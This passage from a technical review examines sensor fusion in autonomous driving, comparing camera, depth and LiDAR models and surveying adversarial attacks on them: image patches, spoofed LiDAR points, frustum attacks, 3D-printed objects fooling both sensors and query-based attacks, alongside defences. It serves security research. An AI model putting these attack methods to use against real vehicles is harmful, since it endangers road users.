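Estimated depth recovers between an eighth and three fifths of the gain from measured depth, and the best estimator for one model is the worst for the other. The last row, where zeros replace the depth input, is a weak baseline because both models learned to rely on depth. A model trained on colour images alone might well score higher.

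The driving dataset KITTI-360 provides that missing baseline. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Arbitrary-Modal Semantic Segmentation*, generated depth maps from its camera recordings and gave them to their fusion model, CMNeXt. CMNeXt scored 65.1 mIoU, while SegFormer, which uses only the colour image, scored 67.0. They suspect the generated depth was too similar to the images to add much. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding real LiDAR data instead gave only 65.3.

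Both experiments used good images. With bad images, estimated depth should help even less.

### TriFusion-AE: estimated depth and text for a LiDAR model

Estimated depth makes more sense as a backup for LiDAR, because a LiDAR fault doesn't affect the camera. Neogi's TriFusion-AE tests this idea by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to recover a clean point cloud from a corrupted one.

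The LiDAR encoder compresses the four values for each point (three coordinates and the reflection strength) into one channel. A small network estimates depth from the camera images, and CLIP, a pretrained image-text model, encodes a written description of the scene. Attention then combines the three outputs, and a decoder rebuilds the point cloud. The baseline has the same LiDAR encoder and decoder but no depth or text. Neogi trained both models on attack-free data from nuScenes-mini, a small subset of nuScenes.

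The tests corrupt only the LiDAR data, in three ways. The first adds Gaussian noise. The second, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the model's error. The third, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random change and adjusts it in many small steps to raise the error further. The table gives the mean squared error of the rebuilt point cloud, so lower is better.

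| Corruption and strength | LiDAR only | With depth and text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 155.8 | 205.7 | +32% |
| Gaussian noise, 10 | 278.4 | 303.0 | +9% |
| Gaussian noise, 20 | 626.2 | 595.5 | −5% |
| Gaussian noise, 60 | 4,080.6 | 3,762.0 | −8% |
| FGSM, 5 | 163.4 | 204.4 | +25% |
| FGSM, 10 | 379.0 | 206.9 | −45% |
| FGSM, 70 | 1,095.9 | 278.3 | −75% |
| PGD, 1 | 154.6 | 204.8 | +32% |
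| PGD, 10 | 171.8 | 205.7 | +20% |
| PGD, 20 | 213.1 | 207.9 | −2% |
| PGD, 70 | 659.1 | 244.7 | −63% |

Fusion is clearly worse under weak corruption and better under strong corruption. For Gaussian noise and PGD, the switch happens between strengths 10 and 20. nuScenes stores coordinates in metres, so unless Neogi rescaled them, fusion starts to do better only when points are typically more than 10 metres out of place, which is a very large error for a LiDAR.

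### Why TriFusion-AE behaves this way

Neogi's proof that fusion always beats LiDAR alone is the weighted-average calculation from earlier, with the images and text as the second estimate. The result holds only when the weight is close to the best one, which depends on the size of the LiDAR error, including any error from an attack. Neogi assumes that training finds this weight, but training ends before the corruption occurs.

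The proof also leaves the term $2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,a^\top b$ out of the squared error, where $a$ is the attack, $b$ is the systematic error of the image-and-text estimate, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the LiDAR. An attacker who pushes the LiDAR data in the direction of $b$ makes this term positive, and fusion may then no longer help.

The fusion step itself probably explains more. In attention, queries determine how much to take of each value, and the output is made up only of values. The published equation is

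$$z_L^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Attn}(Q_L, K_D, V_D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Attn}(Q_L, K_T, V_T)$$

where $L$, $D$ and $T$ stand for LiDAR, depth and text. The LiDAR supplies only the queries $Q_L$, and every value comes from depth or text. If the code follows this equation, the decoder never receives the LiDAR features themselves. That would explain why the error never falls much below 204 even when the LiDAR data are nearly clean, and why it rises so little when they are badly corrupted. A model that mostly ignores its LiDAR is hard to disturb through the LiDAR. Adding the LiDAR features back after the attention step, as transformers usually do, would test this explanation.

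The PGD result is also weaker evidence about attacks than it looks. Neogi used 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a value by at most 0.4 from its random starting point. At strength 70, that starting point lies anywhere between −70 and 70, so the attack is almost entirely random noise. FGSM takes a full-sized step, but its results are erratic. The baseline's error falls from 3,710 at strength 60 to 1,096 at strength 70.

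The Gaussian results don't fit the PGD results either. PGD's random start at strength 70 has about the same variance as Gaussian noise at strength 40 (roughly 1,600), yet the fused model's error is 245 under PGD and 1,785 under Gaussian noise. Its error under Gaussian noise stays within 2% of 205 plus the square of the noise strength, as it would if the fused output barely changed and the test compared that output with the noisy cloud instead of the clean one. In that case, the noise makes up most of both models' errors, and the 8% gap may understate fusion's advantage.

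Neogi acknowledges that the tests cover only simple models and controlled conditions. The tests also include no corrupted camera input and no runs without text, so they can't show what estimated depth contributes. TriFusion-AE is therefore not a good reason to add estimated depth to a LiDAR system.

### Perfect depth in DeLiVER

The strongest results for a depth input come from DeLiVER, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built with the CARLA driving simulator. Each of its 7,885 front-view samples has a colour (RGB) image, a depth map, LiDAR data and data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. The task is semantic segmentation with 25 classes. Some samples contain simulated faults, such as bad exposure or a LiDAR that jitters by up to one degree.

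The table compares SegFormer, which uses RGB alone, with CMNeXt. The scores are mIoU and date from 2023.

| | RGB alone | RGB and depth | RGB, depth, event and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 60.2 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| Fog | 57.3 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Night | 50.5 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| Motion blur | 57.3 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| Over-exposure | 56.6 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Under-exposure | 37.4 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| **All conditions** | 57.2 | 63.6 | 66.3 |

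RGB with depth beats RGB alone in every row, and by 21 points when the image is under-exposed. Adding the event camera and LiDAR to RGB with depth gains at most 3 more points. Without depth they add even less overall, since RGB with LiDAR scores 58.0 and RGB with events 57.5. *Robust Multimodal Semantic Segmentation with Balanced Modality Contributions* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer model, EQUISeg, reaches 65.6 in under-exposed scenes with all four inputs.

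But this depth comes from the simulator and is perfect. Brödermann, Sakaridis and colleagues (2025) argue in *DGFusion* that no real sensor could provide it and that it should count as ground truth rather than as an input. The 21-point gain therefore measures the benefit of perfect, independent depth.

### Removing or corrupting the inputs

Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, used DeLiVER to test what happens when inputs fail. They took five models trained on all four inputs and replaced the missing data with zeros, without retraining. Four inputs give 15 combinations with at least one input left. One metric is the plain average over these. The other is the expected score if each input fails independently with probability $p$:

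$$\text{mIoU}^E(p) = \frac{1}{1-p^4}\sum_{i=1}^{15} p^{k_i}(1-p)^{4-k_i}\,\text{mIoU}_i$$

where $k_i$ is the number of inputs missing in combination $i$.

The ranking depends on the metric. MAGIC has the best plain average (45.0, against 42.0 for StitchFusion), but at $p = 0.05$ StitchFusion leads by 65.8 to 64.5. The plain average weights the loss of three inputs the same as the loss of one, although losing three should be far rarer.

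The next table gives some of the individual combinations. The last row shows FuseAdapt, a newer model. Zhang and Tan (2026) hid inputs at random during training and made the model predict the features of a hidden input from the others.

| | All four | No depth | No RGB | Only RGB | Only event and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.3 | 22.9 | 51.0 | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| GeminiFusion | 66.9 | 16.2 | 54.9 | 15.9 | 1.7 |
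| MAGIC | 66.1 | 42.8 | 58.4 | 42.7 | 1.9 |
| MAGIC++ | 67.3 | 41.2 | 58.3 | 41.1 | 2.2 |
| StitchFusion | 68.2 | 33.7 | 55.7 | 30.9 | 1.9 |
| FuseAdapt | 68.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 37.7 |

Depth appears to be CMNeXt's dominant sensor in Liao and colleagues' benchmark, although they conclude that the model relies too much on RGB. CMNeXt loses 43 points without depth and 15 without RGB, and the other four models also lose more without depth. With RGB missing, any combination that includes depth still scores above 50, while event and LiDAR data together are almost useless in these five models.

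SegFormer, which has the same backbone but takes only RGB input, scores 57.2. All five models fall at least 14 points below that when depth is missing, even though their RGB images are perfect. A car that lost its depth input would do much better to switch to the RGB-only model. FuseAdapt stays just above 57.2, but it has a stronger pretrained backbone, so this isn't a matched comparison.

Losing part of the depth data is almost as harmful as losing all of it. When Liao and colleagues set only a quarter of the depth data to zero, the five models dropped to between 44 and 48, compared with 61 to 63 when they lost a quarter of the RGB data. Real depth maps have gaps, and a map made from LiDAR points is mostly gaps, so a model for a real car should learn from depth maps with the same gaps that its own sensor produces.

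The noise test adds Gaussian noise and random black and white pixels to the inputs, except event data, which get only the black and white pixels. Even at the lowest noise level, the best score is 35.2, from CMNeXt, and at the highest level no model reaches 10. These results can't show whether the extra inputs help or hurt, because all inputs are noisy at once and the benchmark includes no RGB-only model tested under the same noise.

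The expected score also assumes that sensors fail independently. If RGB and depth each fail 10% of the time, both would fail 1% of the time if the failures were independent. But depth estimated from the RGB camera fails whenever the camera does, so both would fail 10% of the time. The car would then have only event and LiDAR data, a combination on which the five older models perform very poorly.

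Tan and colleagues investigated why LiDAR and event cameras contribute so little. In a version of EQUISeg without their balancing method, the fused features had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the depth features and 0.88 to the RGB features, but only 0.11 to the LiDAR features and 0.08 to the event features. Training the model to match features across sensors raised the LiDAR and event similarities to about 0.3, and the average score with missing inputs rose from 41.5 to 44.8.

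### Real sensors in MUSES

*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) is a real-world counterpart to DeLiVER. It has 2,500 labelled scenes recorded in Switzerland by day and night, in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. Each scene has data from an ordinary camera, an event camera, a LiDAR and a radar, but no dense depth map. The scores below are panoptic quality (PQ), which measures how well a model separates individual objects as well as how well it classifies pixels.

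| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 39.4 | 46.9 |
| Camera and event camera | 52.1 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Camera and radar | 52.9 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 44.8 | 51.3 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 54.2 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| All four | 55.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 49.7 | 53.6 |

Every added sensor helps in every condition. LiDAR adds the most at night (8.6 points), when only the camera data degrades, and the least in fog (3.4 points), when the LiDAR data degrades too. In the foggy scenes, 22% of labelled objects have no LiDAR points and another 21% have fewer than ten. A depth map projected from the LiDAR points would miss the same objects.

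The test favours fusion in two ways. The fusion models are larger because each added sensor has its own backbone, and the annotators used the LiDAR and event data to label areas they couldn't make out in the image.

The gain also depends on the model. CMNeXt beat SegFormer by 9 points on DeLiVER, but on MUSES it scores 72.1 mIoU with all four sensors, slightly below SegFormer's 72.5 with the camera alone. DeLiVER's simulated depth is perfect, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the two datasets.

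With real sensors, the camera becomes dominant. In Zhang and Tan's tests on MUSES, which leave out radar, FuseAdapt drops from 77.3 to 54.0 mIoU without the camera, and CMNeXt drops from 46.7 to 3.1. (CMNeXt has a smaller backbone here than in the previous comparison.) With only the camera, FuseAdapt scores 71.1, about 4 points below the version trained on the camera alone. So FuseAdapt, though recent, narrowly fails Yu and colleagues' second test.

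Depth alone also does badly in real recordings. On DSEC, a driving dataset with an event camera, *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?* (2026) reports between 1.4 and 9.7 mIoU for six models given only depth. The five older models scored 51 to 58 with depth alone on DeLiVER. The models and classes differ, and DSEC's segmentation labels come from a model rather than people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

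### Using LiDAR depth as guidance

DGFusion instead teaches the model about depth by training an extra output to predict the distance at each pixel, with LiDAR measurements as the correct answers. Engineers can remove that output after training, but the model keeps the depth features that produced it. The model condenses these features into a depth token for each small window of the image, then adds the token to the queries of the attention step that draws on the LiDAR, radar and event data. It can then learn, for example, to rely less on LiDAR for distant parts of a foggy scene.

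LiDAR points in fog and snow are unreliable training targets. The training therefore ignores the 20% of points where predicted and measured depth differ most, and encourages smooth depth within each object.

| MUSES, PQ | Clear | Fog | Rain | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFormer (camera alone) | 58.3 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 47.8 | 55.2 |
| CAFuser (all four sensors) | 61.4 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
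| DGFusion (all four sensors) | 62.2 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 61.0 |

All three models have the same type of backbone and the same segmentation head, so they are nearly matched. The extra sensors add 4.5 points, and depth guidance adds another 1.3. DGFusion scores 11 points higher than the camera-only model at night and 5 points higher in fog. It still scores 60.2 with only a camera and LiDAR, so the radar and event camera together add less than a point.

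In the ablation by Brödermann and colleagues, the extra depth output alone raises PQ from 59.7 to 60.3, and the depth tokens raise it to 61.0. How the model learns depth matters just as much. With a plain depth loss, without the filtering or smoothing, the full design scores 59.8, almost the same as CAFuser. The depth guidance adds about 2% more parameters and slows the model from 7.0 to 6.8 frames a second.

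On DeLiVER's test set, where scores are lower than in the earlier tables, DGFusion reaches 51.6 mIoU with camera, LiDAR and event data. Adding the simulator's depth map as an input raises this to 56.7, but a real car can't have that map. Without the depth map, DGFusion leads CAFuser by only 0.3 points.

Depth guidance is a cheap improvement for a car that already has LiDAR, because it needs no new sensor. It doesn't provide a backup for a failed sensor, though, because the depth features come from the same camera, LiDAR, radar and event data that the model already uses. Brödermann and colleagues tested DGFusion in bad weather and darkness but didn't switch off a sensor in the trained model, so anyone adopting it would still need to run that test.

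## Testing against deliberate attacks

A model that withstands accidental corruption can still fail under attack, because an attacker looks for the change that does the most harm. TransFusion lost only 2.5 mAP when Yu and colleagues blacked out five of its six cameras. But in *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), Cheng, Choi and colleagues digitally added a one-metre patch to the back of a car, and TransFusion's confidence score for that car fell from 0.66 to 0.07, even though the LiDAR data were clean.

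Other researchers have found fusion models harder to attack than single-sensor ones. Both results can be correct because the studies differ in what the attacker is allowed to do and in the baseline used for comparison.

### What the attacker can change and know

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the system. The attacker may change data from one sensor or several. A digital attack edits the data directly, while a physical attack puts an object in the scene or sends a false signal, such as a laser pulse, to the sensor. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its weights. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and has to learn from the model's outputs or hope that an attack built on another model also works on this one.

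Most digital attacks are norm-bounded, which means that no value may change by more than a set amount. For an attack on the camera image $c$ of a fusion model $f$, with clean LiDAR data $l$ and correct answer $y$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the model's error $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(c+\delta,\, l),\, y\big)$$

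Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. With $\varepsilon = 2$, no pixel's colour value changes by more than 2 of its 256 levels, which a person would hardly notice. For LiDAR, the limit is a distance in metres. A gradient attack solves this problem approximately, using the model's derivatives to find which direction of change raises the error. Neogi used two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, on TriFusion-AE. Zhou and colleagues applied blur to camera-radar models, which is not a gradient attack because nobody optimised the blur against a particular model.

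Defences need to be tested against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and optimise their attacks against the defended model. A defence that stops only attacks built for the undefended model may fail as soon as an attacker learns about it.

### Fusion compared with single-sensor models

The best evidence in favour of fusion comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues, who built matched models for a fair comparison. They started from YOLOv4, a detector that draws 2D boxes around objects in images, and made four versions. One takes only the camera image, and another takes only a depth map computed from the LiDAR points. The early-fusion version feeds both into the first layer. The version they call late fusion has a separate network for each input and joins their features before the detection head, so others would call it mid-level fusion. They trained all four from scratch on Waymo data, because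 pretraining on photographs might have taught the models to ignore the LiDAR.

On clean data, early fusion scored 36.1 mAP, late fusion 35.0, the camera-only model 32.2 and the LiDAR-only model 23.8. The researchers then ran white-box PGD attacks on one sensor at a time, altering either its whole input or only the parts inside the boxes around cars. Under all four attacks, both fusion models did better than the model that used only the attacked sensor. Early fusion was much more robust than late fusion when the attack covered the whole camera image, but the two were nearly equal under the other three attacks. Results on KITTI were similar.

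Comparing fusion with a camera-only model under the same image attack is an easier test to pass than Yu and colleagues' second test. Their test would compare fusion with the clean LiDAR-only model, which scores 23.8.

How the models represent LiDAR data may also partly explain their robustness. AVOD, the 3D detector that Kim and Ghosh used, was very vulnerable to attacks on either sensor, especially the LiDAR. It receives a bird's-eye-view map, which preserves every shift in a point's position, whereas the YOLO models receive a depth map produced by projection and interpolation, which smooth away part of the perturbation. On KITTI, the early-fusion model was so resistant to LiDAR attacks that the researchers suspected it made little use of the LiDAR.

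### Attacks through the camera

Attacks that change only the camera image can fool a detector that also uses LiDAR, even though LiDAR is usually the dominant sensor in 3D detection. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, tested this on AVOD with white-box attacks. The attacks hid 94% of 10,920 detected vehicles and 97% of 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists. They also made AVOD report objects that weren't there, with a success rate of 89% for vehicles. A single patch designed to work on any vehicle hid 64% of them, while patches of random noise hid none.

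AVOD depends mostly on its LiDAR. When the researchers paired the image from one scene with the point cloud from another, 91% of the boxes still matched the LiDAR data. An unrelated image did little harm, but one optimised for the attack hid nearly every object. The LiDAR did make some attacks harder. Creating a false object took more than four times as much distortion per pixel as hiding a real one, probably because a false object has no matching shape in the point cloud.

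Cheng and colleagues extended the test to six fusion detectors and the camera-only BEVFormer, using nuScenes recordings. They had full knowledge of each model and optimised one patch for the road surface and another for the back of a car ahead. For the road patch, they report mAP over seven object classes in one scene, which isn't comparable with scores on the whole dataset. For the car patch, they report the model's average confidence in the car carrying it. They count detections with confidence above 0.3.

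| | mAP, clean | mAP, patch on road | Confidence, clean | Confidence, patch on car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 75.8 | 75.9 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7 | 80.8 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| UVTR | 85.0 | 86.2 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4 | 71.6 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| BEVFusion (Liu and colleagues) | 88.6 | 55.3 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| BEVFusion (Liang and colleagues) | 82.4 | 35.3 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
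| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 51.9 | 51.4 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The patch on the car cuts BEVFormer's confidence by 90% and the fusion models' by 69% to 89%, so LiDAR provides very little protection. A LiDAR-only detector that found this car on clean data would do better than all six fusion models, because the patch didn't change the point cloud and the detector would have lost no confidence.

TransFusion has the largest loss of the six, although it was among the most robust to dirty, dark and missing cameras. Image features still affect its final confidence, which is apparently enough for an attack to succeed. A model's robustness to camera noise is therefore not evidence that it can resist camera attacks.

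The patch on the road affects only the two models called BEVFusion, which miss many objects near it. Both use an image network called Swin Transformer, whose attention layers combine information from distant parts of the picture. Most of the others use ResNet, whose small filters process local detail. When Cheng and colleagues retrained Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion with ResNet, the areas sensitive to attack shrank towards the objects. They therefore recommend ResNet, though they compared only maps of the sensitive areas, not detection scores under attack. Using ResNet also wouldn't stop a patch on the car.

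The road patch works only at close range. A large version reduced the mAP of Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion by 59% to 71% at 7 to 9 metres, but by only 9% at 9.5 metres and almost nothing at 10. It mainly threatens a car that is waiting at a junction or moving slowly. In a partly physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed a patch, photographed it on a road with three pedestrians, and put the photographs into 30 recorded frames. Average detection confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, so this was not a test of a complete car.

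### Attacks through the LiDAR

A LiDAR can't distinguish its own echoes from well-timed pulses from another laser, so an attacker can add false points to its data. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) simulated such points above the roofs of cars in KITTI recordings to hide the cars from the fusion detector MVX-Net. They had full knowledge of the model and allowed only points that a real scanner could record. The attack hid 39% of 100 cars with 20 added points and 99% with 200, although every car remained plainly visible in the camera image.

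More distant cars were easier to hide because they return fewer genuine LiDAR points. MVX-Net attaches its image features to LiDAR data, so it cannot detect a car from the camera alone, even at longer distances, where the camera ought to help most.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested three LiDAR-only detectors and five fusion systems, including AVOD, EPNet and Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo, against an attacker with less knowledge. The attacker could add up to 200 false LiDAR points but didn't know the model and couldn't tamper with the camera. The result depended on where the attacker placed the false points.

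Fusion was effective against the simpler attack, which places a false car in front of the vehicle regardless of what the camera records. The attack often fooled the LiDAR-only detectors, but it succeeded less than 1% of the time against some of the fusion systems. The camera images showed an empty road there, so the systems could discard the false car.

The second attack places the false points in line with a real car, nearer or further away. The camera image shows a car in that direction but can't establish its distance, so it is consistent with the false position. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a box in the image could correspond to. All eight systems were significantly vulnerable to it. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the real car is. The attack can make the system report a false car, miss the real one,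 or put it at the wrong distance.

The camera therefore protects against false LiDAR data only where it has information of its own. It can show that the road ahead is empty, but not whether a visible car is 20 or 40 metres away. Radar might protect against false distances because it measures distance independently, but these tests did not include it.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that a single object can fool both sensors at once, because its shape affects both the image and the point cloud. This weakens a common reason for expecting fusion to be secure, which is that an attacker would have to fool two very different sensors at the same moment. They optimised the shapes of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, using full knowledge of the fusion systems in Apollo and Autoware.AI. The altered objects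 looked slightly worn or broken.

More than 91% of the attacks succeeded in tests on 100 KITTI scenes for each of three object types. Objects designed for one fusion system also fooled another about 75% of the time. The researchers then 3D-printed the objects. A real LiDAR on a car failed to detect a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up both sensors missed it at 85% to 90% of the positions tested. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

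Apollo and Autoware.AI both merge finished detections with fixed rules, so this result also concerns late fusion. Keeping the detectors separate stops an error in one from spreading to the other, but it doesn't help when the same object causes both to fail.

Adding radar does not rule out such attacks either. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zhu, Miao and colleagues designed one type of object that affects LiDAR, camera and radar together. Two small objects of this type continuously hid another vehicle from a real test vehicle's perception system.

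*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, November 2026) reports an attack that needs no knowledge of the model's internals. A language model repeatedly edits the description of a pedestrian, other software turns each description into a 3D figure, and a simulation places the figure in nuScenes scenes. The only feedback is the detectors' boxes and confidence scores. The targets are YOLOv10x, a camera-only 2D detector, and MambaFusion, a camera-LiDAR detector (not the MambaFusion by Narayanan and colleagues). The table gives the percentage of trials in which each detector missed the figure.

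| Figure optimised against | Camera detector | Fusion detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary figure) | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Camera detector only | 78.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 |
| Fusion detector only | 15.0 | 87.0 | 13.7 |
| Both detectors | 68.0 | 96.0 | 64.0 |

An attack designed for the camera detector barely affects the fusion detector, raising its miss rate from 20% to 23%. Fusion no longer protects against an attacker who can query the fusion detector. The same figures also work unchanged on Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion, which has a miss rate of 98.7% against them.

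The last row suggests that a separate camera detector is still worth having. Even when the attacker targeted both detectors, the camera detector found a third of the figures that the fusion detector missed. Both detectors missed the figure in 64% of trials, close to the 65% or so expected if their misses were independent ($0.68 \times 0.96$).

However, these miss rates may be too high, because a 3D detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half, which is strict for something as narrow as a pedestrian. The fusion detector may have reported some of the "missed" figures slightly out of place, and a car might still have braked for them. The strict rule could also explain why the detector missed a fifth of the ordinary figures.

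The opposite attack makes both sensors report the same false object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) simulates this by adding a picture of an object to the image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. It reports that the attack succeeded against a fusion model in 85.5% of cases across 400 KITTI scenes. Carrying out the attack on a real road would require two synchronised devices.

Deliberate attacks on sensor fusion have received little study. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on attacks against driving perception and found that only a few targeted fusion.

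### Why the results disagree

The most important difference between these tests is whether the attacker took the fused model into account. In both Li, Du and colleagues' results and Hallyburton and colleagues' experiments with false cars, fusion resisted an attack aimed at one sensor but failed when the attacker allowed for the other sensor. Testing a fusion model with an existing camera attack will therefore make fusion look safer than it is.

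This can't explain the favourable result from Wang, Wu and colleagues, because they optimised their attacks against the fusion models. Their result does depend on the strength of the attack. They trained their defences with $\varepsilon = 2$ and found that all the models did badly under the strongest full-image attacks. Yang, Lin and colleagues allowed changes of 16 levels, eight times as much, in the attacks that defeated their three-input detector. Park, Liu and colleagues set no fixed limit and looked for the smallest change that worked. A patch can change pixels completely, but only within a small area.

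The task also matters, because Wang, Wu and colleagues' models draw boxes on an image, and even their LiDAR input is in image form. Most of the other studies concern 3D detection, where the score depends on distance, which LiDAR measures. An attacker who moves LiDAR points therefore corrupts a 3D detector's main source of information.

It is less clear how much protection the dominant sensor gives. As in the averaging example, an input with a low weight should give an attacker less influence, and Cheng and colleagues make a similar argument for neural networks. But AVOD and TransFusion both depend mostly on LiDAR, and attacks on the camera image still make them miss cars, so a low weight on the camera doesn't reliably limit an attacker's influence.

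The protection fusion offers also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker can hide a car by lowering the model's confidence below its detection threshold, which may require corrupting only one sensor, whereas creating a false car usually requires false evidence in the data from both. Fusion should therefore protect better against unnecessary braking than against collisions, even though preventing collisions is more important.

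### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data and computes new attacks as the model changes. It works reasonably well for many single-sensor models, but the results for fusion models are disappointing.

Wang, Wu and colleagues trained their fusion models against attacks on the image, the LiDAR data or both, then ran new white-box attacks on the trained models. Training against full-image attacks made early fusion less robust to image attacks, except very strong ones, which defeated every model. The same training made late fusion more robust, but only to full-image attacks. The difference in robustness between early and late fusion nearly disappeared.

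Training a model against attacks on one sensor also tended to make it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. The effect was large for models trained against full-image attacks and smaller for those trained against LiDAR attacks, probably because the model learns to rely less on the attacked sensor and more on the other. The exception was late fusion trained against LiDAR attacks inside the boxes around cars, which lost no robustness to image attacks.

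Accuracy on clean data also fell. The table shows mAP on clean KITTI data after training against attacks on the whole input. AVOD's score covers cars only.

| Attacks used in training | None | Image | LiDAR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 47.8 | 41.1 | 39.8 | 42.4 |
| Late fusion | 45.0 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| AVOD | 74.4 | 68.5 | 65.3 | 67.2 |

The loss was larger on Waymo, where training against image attacks lowered the early-fusion model's score from 36.1 to 20.0. The ordinary LiDAR-only model scored 23.8, so removing the camera would have worked better than this training.

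Training against attacks on both sensors at once worked best, but the gains were small. Early fusion became somewhat more robust to attacks on the whole image or point cloud, while late fusion was still less robust to image attacks than it was without this training. Every jointly trained model was also less robust than the original to LiDAR attacks limited to cars. This defence is hard to recommend because these limited attacks are closer to what someone could do on a road.

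The choice of training attacks mattered more than the choice of sensor. Joint training with attacks only inside the boxes around cars almost always made models more robust than training with attacks on the whole input, even when the test attacks covered the whole input. It also reduced accuracy less, leaving early fusion at 44.6 on clean KITTI data and AVOD at 71.3. Training against attacks on every pixel apparently makes the model's predictions too conservative. In one example, a model trained this way predicted a box far larger than the car.

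Park, Liu and colleagues compared adversarial training with other defences for AVOD. The table gives the success rate of their image attacks on vehicles.

| Defence | Hiding a vehicle | Creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 89% |
| Training on blur, fog, snow and similar | 92% | 85% |
| Kim and Ghosh's worst-case training | 87% | 81% |
| The same, with their learned fusion layer | 80% | 39% |
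| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Training on ordinary distortions hardly helped, so robustness to bad weather doesn't carry over to attacks. Kim and Ghosh's training protected the same detector well against random noise in one sensor, but it stopped few attempts to hide vehicles. Their fusion layer was better at preventing false objects. Adversarial training helped most against hiding, but it lowered accuracy on clean data, and nearly two thirds of the attacks still succeeded.

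### Checking one sensor against another

A consistency check looks for contradictions in the sensor data instead of making the model resist the attack. If the LiDAR reports a car and the camera shows an empty road, something is wrong. LIFE, one of the defences Hallyburton and colleagues describe, compares the two sensors' detections and their raw data. Two others, CARLO and ShadowCatcher, check the LiDAR data for physical contradictions, such as laser beams that seem to pass through a solid car, or a car that casts the wrong shadow in the point cloud.

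The frustum attack evaded existing defences against LiDAR spoofing because its false points agree with the camera image. Cao, Wang and colleagues' cone goes undetected in both sensors' data, so a consistency check has nothing to compare. A phantom object that appears in both sensors' data passes the check, and the system may even treat it as more credible as a result. Consistency checks therefore work against an attacker who doesn't know about them or can reach only one sensor, but they are much weaker against an adaptive attacker.

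Checks that compare sensors can also raise too many false alarms if they treat every disagreement as an attack. In Cao, Jaber and colleagues' test on clean nuScenes recordings, only one of the two detectors found the object in 31% of cases. The checks would have to look for unusual disagreement, such as a large car 10 metres ahead that only one sensor detects.

Cheng and colleagues point out that even after a correct alarm, the system has to decide which sensor to trust. Braking for anything either sensor reports would defeat many attempts to hide a car, but it would also let anyone with a suitable laser stop traffic.

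Two proposals from 2026 look for inconsistencies within the camera data instead. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of different tasks on the same image, such as object boxes and object outlines. This could help with traffic lights and signs, which LiDAR can't read. *AD²* (2026) describes a network that compares three overlapping cameras over two successive moments. A digital change to one camera's images may break the agreement between cameras, but a printed patch is a physical object that all the cameras should see consistently.

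### Finding the odd one out

Yang, Lin and colleagues built a consistency check into the fusion model itself. A small network compares the features from their detector's three inputs (camera image, LiDAR depth and stereo depth) and estimates the probability $o_i$ that input $i$ is the corrupted one, with a fourth probability for the case in which all are clean. The model also computes four fused versions $e_i$ of the features. Three of them each leave out one input, and the fourth uses everything. The output is their weighted sum:

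$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\, e_i$$

If the network is sure that the camera image has been attacked, nearly all the weight goes to the version without it.

The researchers trained only the new network and the fusion layers, and left the three feature networks unchanged. This takes less computation than retraining the whole model and avoids the loss of accuracy on clean data that Wang, Wu and colleagues found. During training, they attacked one input at a time and optimised each attack against the complete defended model. They also tested the defence against adaptive white-box attackers who knew about it. On KITTI, the defence improved on earlier ones by 19.7% to 48.2% under single-source attacks, without lowering accuracy on clean data.

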